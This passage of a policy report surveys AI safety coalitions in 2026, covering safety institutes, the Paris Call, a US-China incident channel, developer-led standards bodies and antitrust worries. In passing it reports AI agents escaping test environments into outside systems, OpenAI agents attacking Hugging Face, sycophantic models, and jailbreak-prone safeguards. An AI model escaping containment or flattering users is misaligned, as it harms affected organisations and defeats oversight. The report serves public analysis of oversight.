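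Speed is a more practical worry. The Panel met its July deadline with a preliminary report, and its first full one is not due until 2027. It plans to issue thematic briefs in the meantime, but Oweke points out that these go through less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. He also notes that the UN's climate and biodiversity panels spend years on each assessment, much of that time on review. Both AI reports are fast by comparison, and the Safety Report has so far had more outside checking than the Panel's.

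The American vote against the Panel's appointment may make it harder for the Panel to get information from the leading developers, most of which are in the United States. The Panel's best defence is that its members speak for themselves and not for their governments. It weakened that defence slightly by describing a UN-based platform as "one promising option" for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists. The suggestion may be sensible, but a sceptical government could read it as a UN body recommending the UN.

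Bengio and colleagues narrowed their second edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, partly to complement the Panel's work. They left out subjects such as bias, environmental impacts and copyright, which the first edition had covered. The Panel did not narrow its scope in return, and its report also covers cyberattacks, loss of control and the weaknesses of evaluation.

The UN mandate, set out in Resolution 79/325, also keeps the Panel out of military matters. The Panel interprets this as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technology where it concerns the military domain. On such misuse by non-state actors, it says only that AI is lowering the expertise required and that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. The Safety Report, by contrast, devotes a section to biological and chemical weapons. Britain has promised to look for a long-term home for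 the report, and if governments ever choose the UN, they will have to decide how much of that section could move there.

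## Case histories: coalitions led by governments

### The Network

Britain and the United States signed a memorandum on testing advanced AI on 1 April 2024, when their AI safety institutes were less than six months old. The two countries planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model and hoped to exchange staff. On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent to cooperate on the science of AI safety. That November, the US government hosted the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had ten members, in San Francisco.

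Germany and Italy had signed in Seoul but weren't among the ten founding members, while Kenya joined without having signed. Governments could take part without having their own institute. Australia was a founding member, but its Department of Industry planned to establish an institute only in the first half of 2026.

Among the members, Britain and the United States had technical staff and agreements with leading developers. Singapore organised much of the testing in several languages, and other members supplied translations and reviewers. Australia and Canada led work on the risks of AI-generated content. Most members could therefore help with languages or methods, but few besides the British and Americans had first-hand knowledge of unreleased models.

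Proposals from 2024 would have given the Network a secretariat and tiers of membership. The secretariat's staff could have organised the tests, kept the records and continued the work if a member's government changed its mind. Tiers would have separated members that could receive confidential results from those that could not. An institute that had promised a developer confidentiality could then have asked the developer to approve a short list of partners. But some governments might have stayed away rather than join the outer tier.

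The founders adopted neither idea, and national institutes do the secretariat's work instead. The American institute was the chair at the launch, and in San Diego in December 2025 its British counterpart became coordinator. This arrangement is cheap and needs no negotiation over a budget. But it gives one government considerable influence over the agenda, and the joint work would probably suffer if that government lost interest.

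The Network developed something like tiers anyway, with no rules on how a country enters the inner one. Three institutes ran the first joint exercise, and pairs of institutes have done the most sensitive work, such as the British and American tests of two models before their release in 2024. Two governments can agree on how to protect each other's secrets more easily than ten can. Australia and Canada, although already members of the Network, signed a separate memorandum under which their institutes will exchange information on risks, methods, tools and evaluations.

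American politics put the most strain on the Network. The Trump administration took office two months after the launch, and in June 2025 it dropped the word "safety" from the name of the American institute. Britain had already replaced "safety" with "security" in the name of its own. The Network made a similar change in San Diego, taking a name that refers only to measurement, evaluation and science. That probably made it easier for American officials to stay. The choice of Britain as coordinator was also consistent with the third joint exercise that summer, in which the United States wasn't a listed participant.

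The Network survived its most powerful member's change of policy largely because membership requires so little. A state leaves a coalition when the burdens of membership outweigh the benefits, but a member of the Network can stay and do nothing. The Network's survival is therefore weak evidence that its members value each other's work. The three exercises and the guidance document of July 2026 are better evidence, because they took staff time that no one could have required members to give.

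British ministers have also looked for partners outside the Network. In April 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). She said UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos had made many other countries keen to learn from the institute. They were interested because it could test a model they couldn't get. Five months later, Britain found that it couldn't take that ability for granted.

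### British access to American models

The White House is not a party to UK AISI's voluntary agreements with developers, but in September 2026 it was able to interrupt them.

The first public sign was a letter that month from the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, to a parliamentary committee. He acknowledged that the institute didn't have Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, which the company said was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. He added that the institute still saw some of the world's most capable models early and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

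Politico then reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test their newest models before they shared them with UK AISI. Until that report, withholding the model could have been Anthropic's own decision. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. On 25 September, Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

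The news came at a bad moment for the British prime minister, Andy Burnham. He had met Trump in New York on 22 September and spent that week presenting Britain as an "honest broker" that could help write global standards for AI. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation as a "globalist scheme".

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had changed its mind and that American developers could again give Britain early access. Reuters' account of the story, published in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), said representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The next day Narayan, the AI minister, said UK AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

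On 28 September, three days after Kelly's article, UK AISI published its findings on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks. This is consistent with the article, because the findings came from tests the institute ran before OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The institute can keep publishing for weeks after a developer stops supplying models, so its publications are a poor guide to its current access.

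Narayan's example is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Gemini 4 Argon is a Google model and the September reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic. His statement shows that Britain was testing at least one new American model in October, but he didn't list the others. It is unconfirmed whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

Accounts of the original request differ too. Politico reported that UK AISI had to wait until American officials had tested a model. The Telegraph reported that the administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release, and LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* calls the request a ban. A wait of a few days would have done little damage, but one that lasted until just before launch would have had the same effect as a ban, because the British testers would have had no time left.

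It is also unclear when the policy began. A senior American official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, either Astra went through an American review before UK AISI tested it, or OpenAI was an exception. When Narayan announced the return of the institute's access in October, British ministers had never confirmed that it had lost access more widely.

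The reason for the reversal is equally uncertain. LBC, citing the Telegraph, credits lobbying by Narayan, the British minister. Another possible reason is that the administration was becoming less hostile to safety measures. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents. Both explanations are plausible, but Narayan's allies have an obvious reason to prefer the first.

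Britain provided skilled testers and the companies provided models. Both sides gained, which probably helped the arrangement recover within about three weeks of the first reports. It was vulnerable because it also depended on the US government's tolerance. The American request may have had no legal force, but Anthropic had good reason to take it seriously. Earlier in the year, as Bloomberg reported, the US government had blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

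### The Paris Call

President Macron brought together about 50 people on 9 November 2026, some in Paris and others by video. The meeting followed up on talks between political leaders and AI companies at the G7 summit in Évian on 17 June, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relays a statement from the Élysée, the French president's office. The meeting ended with a declaration, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

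The Canadian and Dutch governments also published the declaration, with different lists of signatories. Canada's list is in the Prime Minister's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), and the Dutch foreign ministry's is in *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), on Government.nl.

| Signatories | Canadian list, 9 November | Dutch list, 10 November |
|---|---|---|
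| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | The same six, plus Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom |
| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Cohere, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Synthesia, Sakana AI, Domyn, Black Forest Labs | The same, without Sakana AI |
| Civil society | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | None |

Six states and nine companies therefore appear on both lists. The declaration was open to new endorsements, so the three extra states, whose leaders had all attended, may have signed slightly later. Later signings would also fit the 17 states that Head Topics reported later in the month, presumably for the same call. The Dutch list omits Sakana AI, a Japanese company, possibly by mistake.

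The Dutch list is the best evidence that Britain signed the declaration. 10 Downing Street's *PM call with President Macron of France* (2026) describes the event as a call that Burnham joined, but the British government published it before the Élysée posted the declaration.

The wording also varies. In the Dutch and French versions, the signatories agree on the urgency of results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, the only item listed that would involve one party checking on the others.

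*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but the United States didn't sign. Representatives of the UN and the OECD also attended, but neither organisation is on the lists of signatories. Google, Meta and the Chinese government didn't sign either. Of the six companies that had signed the White House accord in September, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed in Paris.

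The declaration divides the commitments as follows:

- All signatories will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared public repository, which could hold test protocols and risk assessments.
- Governments will give whistleblowers secure and confidential channels for raising concerns about systemic risks.
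- Developers will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will also put in place ways to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use.

The weaker passages are as informative as these commitments. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already lets in an outside tester of its choice could reasonably claim to comply without changing anything. Developers merely "acknowledge" the risk of abliteration, which means altering a model so it no longer refuses harmful requests. This is a particular danger with open-weight models because developers can't control copies that other people run.

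Governments were just as careful. They "recognize the need" for laws that settle who is responsible for large-scale damage. ABC Color, in its account of the French statement, described this as a commitment to clarify those responsibilities. On serious incidents, the signatories agreed only to explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They have not yet decided whether to create one or who would run it.

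Critics concentrated on enforcement. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the call lacks enforcement power, and Stanciuc's article points out that it sets no shared limits on risk. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, had no objection to the content, but said in Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". According to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026), the French statement included no implementation timetable or sanctions. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* said the commitments might not achieve much without the United States and China.

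The criticism is mostly right, but it applies more to some countries than others. The signatories promise to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised. In France, Finland and the Netherlands, companies must follow the AI Act anyway, and the European Commission can fine them. Martin-Bariteau's point has more force in Canada, where the government also has another interest to balance, having recently announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, one of the companies that signed. The public repository will be the easiest promise for outsiders to check, since anyone will be able to see whether it is still empty in a year.

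The Paris Call is so far closer to an appeal than to a working coalition. Its host got it started by choosing a convenient time, the opening day of the annual Paris Peace Forum, and by asking little of the signatories. The signatories point to the Network for the technical work needed to keep it going. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, offered the expertise of her country's institute but said that states could oversee models in different ways, Libnanews reported. Those differences will make a common framework harder to write.

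Burnham used the Paris meeting to promote his plan for a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He wants the members of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree on it. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he sets out four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and use of AI for the public good. He also offers UK AISI's expertise to other countries. The institute is to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

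Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of a Politico article from early December, calls the plan a "coalition of the willing". It lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight schedule among the obstacles. Macron could publish his declaration without American or Chinese signatures, but both countries belong to the G20. Either could veto a compact that needed every member's agreement, and a compact without that requirement would look much like the Paris Call.

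### The American and Chinese incident channel

At the end of a summit in Washington on 25 September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for their governments to tell each other about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their governments' announcements of this, which differ slightly. The White House wrote of "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote of "AI" and put the exchange "in November 2026". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

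The two leaders also seemed to want different things from the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China's position was the same. Xi said the two countries were able to keep AI under human control and had a responsibility to do so. An incident channel suits both positions because each government can use it without restricting its developers.

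The United States and China can each share information about AI accidents in their own territory, but they must first obtain it. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports several American specialists' views on how the channel might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said both governments would need domestic systems that make large AI companies report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one country notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff.

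It is difficult to choose the threshold for a warning. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings, but so many more that officials could start to ignore them. Under Chan's, a warning might come only after the harm had occurred. Chan's colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during research from deliberate attacks, and said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

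Bessent said in a November speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations that the channel was still under construction. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. That would be a much more ambitious step. Testing methods are easier to share than models, but two months earlier the administration had been reluctant to let even a British agency test American models without a review.

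It is unconfirmed whether the exchange due by November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) described it as still to come. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The two governments had agreed on a purpose, but there was no public evidence of a working mechanism.

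Fear of a misunderstanding gives both governments a reason to keep a channel open. If an American model attacked a Chinese power station by accident, the US government would badly want the Chinese government to know it was an accident. That would be true even when relations are at their worst, which is when a channel could be most valuable.

But a government that reports an escaped model also reveals a security failure, and perhaps a capability its rival didn't know about, so it may prefer to wait and hope that nobody notices. Triolo said the channel's durability would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that the summit's limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow.

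### The Alignment Project

Coalitions have found it easier to pool money than to pool models or secrets. UK AISI launched its research fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 with £15 million. The first partners included the Canadian AI safety institute, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund's total, which Narayan later told Parliament was up to £27 million.

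Most partners contributed money, while Amazon offered researchers credits for computing power and UK AISI supplied the staff who run the project. A pound from Canada pays for as much research as a pound from OpenAI, so if one funder left, the project would lose that funder's share but the rest of the work could go on. This makes the project much less vulnerable to a single partner's decision than British model testing, where one refusal can rule out a test.

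Joining also places little burden on the companies. A grant doesn't delay a product or expose a fault in a particular model just before its launch, and a company can use whatever methods the researchers publish. The Canadian government takes part in a larger programme than it might have started alone. No partner has to accept a new rule or let an outsider into its laboratory.

Anthropic and OpenAI are helping to pay for research into problems with their own kind of product, which creates a conflict of interest. A researcher who hopes for another grant might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses a funder. Having a public institute at the centre and a mix of funders reduces that risk but can't remove it.

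The fund is also modest. The full £27 million, which will pay for more than one round of grants, is less than half of UK AISI's planned budget for 2026/27 alone. Grants also don't guarantee access to models. Researchers can develop a method on open-weight models, but they still need a developer's permission to test it on the most capable unreleased ones.

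## Case histories: coalitions led by developers

In October 2023, almost two years before Britain launched the Alignment Project, the four developers that founded the Frontier Model Forum and several philanthropic donors promised more than $10 million to an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers. Three of those developers are now planning their own regulator.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Forum is a non-profit association with a small staff. Chris Meserole, formerly of the Brookings Institution, became its first executive director in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. In July 2026, TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* described Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum. TechCentral did not count Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, which it placed just behind the frontier.

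In March 2025 the Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats from outsiders, and new capabilities that could cause serious harm. For example, if Anthropic finds a prompt that gets past Claude's safeguards, it can privately warn OpenAI and Google. The same prompt often works on other companies' models, so the warning lets them fix the fault before criminals find it. Sending the warning takes Anthropic little effort, and Anthropic can expect similar warnings in return.

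Such warnings are a club good, so a developer outside the Forum has no right to receive them, even if its own model has the same weakness. Because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders can't tell how many warnings the members have sent or held back.

The Forum publishes issue briefs and technical reports on subjects such as tests for biological risk and developers' written rules for handling dangerous capabilities. They deal with methods and don't grade the members' models. The Forum can't penalise a member that ignores them, and it would struggle to acquire that power because its members fund it and can resign.

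### Rivals as testers

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results that August. They ran the tests through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let outside software send requests to a model, and each company relaxed some of its usual safeguards for the other's tests.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on questions designed to catch invented facts, and they declined to answer up to 70 per cent of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, answered more often but made more mistakes. The models couldn't browse the web during these tests, so the results are a poor guide to how often either company's products would mislead a user with search switched on.

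Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. It found o3 at least as well behaved as its own models, which makes its criticisms of the other OpenAI models easier to believe. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help simulated users with harmful requests. Every model from either company except o3 showed some sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and go along with their mistakes.

A rival developer has the skilled staff and computing power that many outside testers lack, and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. It also has a reason to exaggerate them, or to use its access to learn how a competing product works. Wired reported in early August 2025 that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaching its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would keep access open for safety tests.

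It is unconfirmed whether the two companies have repeated the exercise. They came close to an agreement that would have formalized it, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. The contract would have been legally binding. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* reported that each side would have received API access to the other's commercially available models and promised not to keep the other's data.

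Mint described the talks as still under way in September 2026, but the South Korean broadcaster SBS, covering the same story in *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, dated them to early in the year. SBS also reported that a person familiar with the talks didn't know whether the companies had concluded the agreement before OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Both companies declined to comment. The earlier date fits The Information's title better. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, noted that nobody had presented the agreement as complete.

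Even a signed contract would have come too late for the most worrying cases, because customers already have access to a commercially available model, and the attack on Hugging Face involved an unreleased one. In September Musk proposed that competing labs test one another's models before release. That could catch faults in time, but each company would have to show its competitors a product shortly before launching it.

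### A self-regulator for frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a plan for a new American watchdog with the power to screen the most advanced AI models. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) was the first to report it. Hassabis had worked on the plan for months and had discussed it with almost every major lab before publishing it. He decided to publish after seeing what Anthropic's Mythos model could do in cybersecurity, which he called a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026).

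In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that AI with all human cognitive abilities was probably only a few years away. He proposed a new body that would test frontier models, as defined by a set of benchmarks, for cyber, biological and deception risks. Developers would submit their models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. If the dangers grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs.

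Developers would provide most of the money. Most board members would be independent technical experts, and the rest would represent industry, government and open-source developers. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt unless their models reached the frontier.

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, but almost every firm that sells securities to the American public must belong to it, and it can fine or expel firms that break its rules. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves those rules and can overturn FINRA's penalties. Hassabis kept the main elements of this arrangement by calling for federal oversight and, eventually, compulsory tests.

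Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sam Altman of OpenAI praised the plan within a day or so, and Musk called it "a good starting point for discussions". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supported the general direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with the legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) explained that the companies had first wanted a federal role, but a draft executive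 order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration.

The working title is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. Stan lists three reported functions: setting standards for testing models before release, setting standards for reporting safety incidents, and certifying outside auditors. Hassabis's plan centred on running the tests, which is not among these functions. Reports did not specify how the authority would enforce its standards.

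Without federal backing, the comparison with FINRA is much weaker. A broker that FINRA expels loses much of its business, while a developer that leaves the new authority might lose only a certificate. Hassabis told Axios that the "frontier" label would be "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset". Prestige may persuade a younger company to join, but it is unlikely to stop an established one from releasing a model it has spent billions on. Certification would matter more if large customers or insurers refused to deal with developers that lacked it.

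The authority's launch is unconfirmed. One news aggregator reported in October that it had launched, but The Information's sources expected a launch at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. The sources' account is more reliable because they had firsthand knowledge of the plans, and because the companies had not yet chosen a chief executive in late September.

The authority's founders could draw on public expertise even without public oversight. In October, Britain's AISI offered to help with industry-wide work on standards. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stresses that the institute isn't seeking to impose requirements on developers, and that the resulting practices could later inform formal standards.

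### Permanent outside evaluators

Amodei made a different proposal on 12 September, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators to have permanent access to AI companies to verify safety measures, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Anthropic promised to give such evaluators access like that of its own employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

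Unlike an ordinary tester, someone with an employee's access might follow a model through training, read internal reports of faults and see whether managers acted on them. Mint says the purpose is to examine both how models behave and how companies respond to serious safety problems. Such access could reveal dangers that a test just before release would miss, such as those METR investigated after the Hugging Face attack.

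The value of an evaluator's access depends heavily on its terms. Employees normally owe their employer confidentiality, and the employer can dismiss them. An evaluator on the same terms could tell the public almost nothing, even after learning a great deal. To be independent, evaluators would need the right to publish their main findings and some protection against losing access because of those findings.

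By early December, no one had publicly confirmed that a permanent evaluator had started work at either company. A few months is a short time to vet outsiders and agree on security rules, so the delay doesn't show bad faith. But both pledges are voluntary, and either company could interpret "employee-like" narrowly.

Some members of Congress want to replace such promises with law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a draft of the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. A developer could not end this arrangement if it disliked a result.

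### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September describes four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment.
- An internal team makes sure that those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
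- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and oversees the repairs.

The signatories also agreed to meet and establish common standards. Trump called the voluntary accord "morally binding" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). According to the text, it "may make sense to codify" these steps later.

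The layers resemble the checks large companies use for their accounts, except that accountants follow rules somebody else has written. Under the accord, each developer decides what its controls are meant to do, and the external auditor assesses whether they are "operating as intended". A company with modest aims could therefore pass an audit that a more ambitious one would fail.

On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 the companies are to form the internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will put internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" for a board committee to review compliance by the same date.

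An auditor hired on the last day of December could therefore spend its first month without minimum standards to audit against. Hiring the auditor first may have a practical advantage, since an experienced auditor could help the company write the standards, but the auditor would then be judging rules it had helped to write.

Hashim and colleagues write that the White House set the December deadline. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, says the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on it. This account fits the White House's own statement better. Neither account mentions a penalty for missing the deadline. The companies had four weeks to hire an outside evaluator, so those already working with one had an obvious advantage.

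The administration's support for outside auditors was new. Its officials had distrusted many of the best-qualified evaluators because of their links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good and whose supporters often favour slower AI development. A developer choosing an auditor in December might therefore prefer a large accounting or security firm acceptable to the White House, even if a specialist evaluator understands the models better.

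The developer chooses and pays its own auditor. The auditor has a reason to be lenient because it wants the contract renewed and can't do its work without access to the developer's models. The planned standards authority might not solve this problem, because developers would set it up and it would certify the auditors who examine them.

Hassabis wrote that the money for his proposed body would probably come mostly from industry, because it would need to attract skilled staff and pay for large-scale testing. He has a point, given that CAISI's base budget is only $11 million. But the source of the money matters less than who controls it. The independent majority on his proposed board could help. Alternatively, developers could pay a compulsory fee to a regulator, which would appoint auditors for fixed terms. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science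 and Trade Committee, lists independent verification of safety claims and legal powers to obtain models among the gaps in Britain's own regulation.

### Cartel or safety measure

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American labs on 13 September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He said he accepted the need for guardrails but objected to "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere signed the Paris Call two months later.

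Safety rules can harm small competitors even when nobody intends it. Suppose certification costs every developer $20 million a year. That is 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $20 billion, but 10 per cent for one with sales of $200 million. Hassabis's exemption for start-ups addresses part of this objection, but it would stop protecting a small company once its model reached the frontier, which is when the company would start to threaten the established labs.

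Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, has a similar worry. Amodei had asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so labs could discuss some safety matters. According to Fladgate, Ferguson said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulation. He said this could look like "moat digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out.

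On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (now SpaceXAI) in California, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) explains that the plaintiffs built the case almost entirely on public statements and don't claim that the safety concerns are fake.

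The plaintiffs argue that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead, and the order of the executives' statements is central to their case. Amodei wrote that a waiver would be needed. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

But Lehane was talking about work on a standards body, while the alleged agreement is to slow down. American courts usually weigh the benefits of common standards against any harm to competition. They are far more hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they offer customers, and a good motive may not help. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding to protect public safety. An agreement on how to test models is therefore much easier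 to defend than one on how quickly to improve them, and Hassabis's proposal includes both.

Altman has publicly defended coordination. According to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*, he said it was "great for our industry" to want enough time "to do this safely", and that people get very scared at any suggestion that some companies might not do the right thing. This explains why the companies want to cooperate, but it doesn't answer Gomez's question about who takes part.

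A law could remove much of the antitrust problem. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models improve, so companies would be obeying a regulator and wouldn't need to agree among themselves. Hashim and colleagues point out that most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### Who joins and who stays out

The American developers have joined these arrangements in different combinations:

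| Developer | Frontier Model Forum | Planned standards authority | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Founder | Planner | Signed |
| OpenAI | Founder | Planner | Signed |
| Google | Founder | Planner | Signed |
| Microsoft | Founder | Not a reported planner | Did not sign |
| Meta | Joined in 2024 | Not a reported planner | Signed |
| Amazon | Joined in 2024 | Not a reported planner | Did not sign |
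| xAI | Outside in July 2026 | Not a reported planner | Signed |

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips behind these models, also signed the accord. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called warnings of catastrophe irresponsible, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has argued that labs already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace without coordination. Both could accept the accord because it leaves each company in control of its own safety work and doesn't require it to accept limits that a competitor helped to set.

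One reason for rivals to cooperate is that the public may blame the whole industry for one company's accident. Another is fear of government intervention. Earlier in 2026, according to ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety*, the White House temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. OpenAI also delayed a wide release under pressure from the administration. Companies that had seen officials intervene at short notice had good reason to prefer a predictable 30-day review, especially one they had helped to design.

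That second motive could also break up the coalition. Developers might have less use for an authority of their own if Congress created a regulator, as three bills before it would do. If the threat of regulation faded, the companies least convinced by the safety argument would have less reason to keep funding the authority.

Chinese developers have the least reason to join. Hassabis wants his standards to cover frontier models from every country, but the only pressure he proposes is exclusion from the American market. That may not matter much to a developer of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, argues that security comes from broad access to the technology, and China has called for a global AI organisation open to all countries rather than one led by Washington.

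## The incidents of 2026: who investigated and who could compel

During 2026, AI agents repeatedly escaped from their training or testing environments into other organisations' systems. Each escape tested whether anyone could notice it, obtain the facts, warn those affected and correct the fault.

Three cases have left enough of a public record to compare: the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, another OpenAI agent's entry into an Australian government portal, and a test that UK AISI ran itself. This is a small sample. By the end of September, Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all confirmed containment failures, and OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Fladgate. The sample is also unusual, because in each case someone other than the developer told the public first, and incidents known only to a developer may look quite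 different.

### Hugging Face: investigators by invitation

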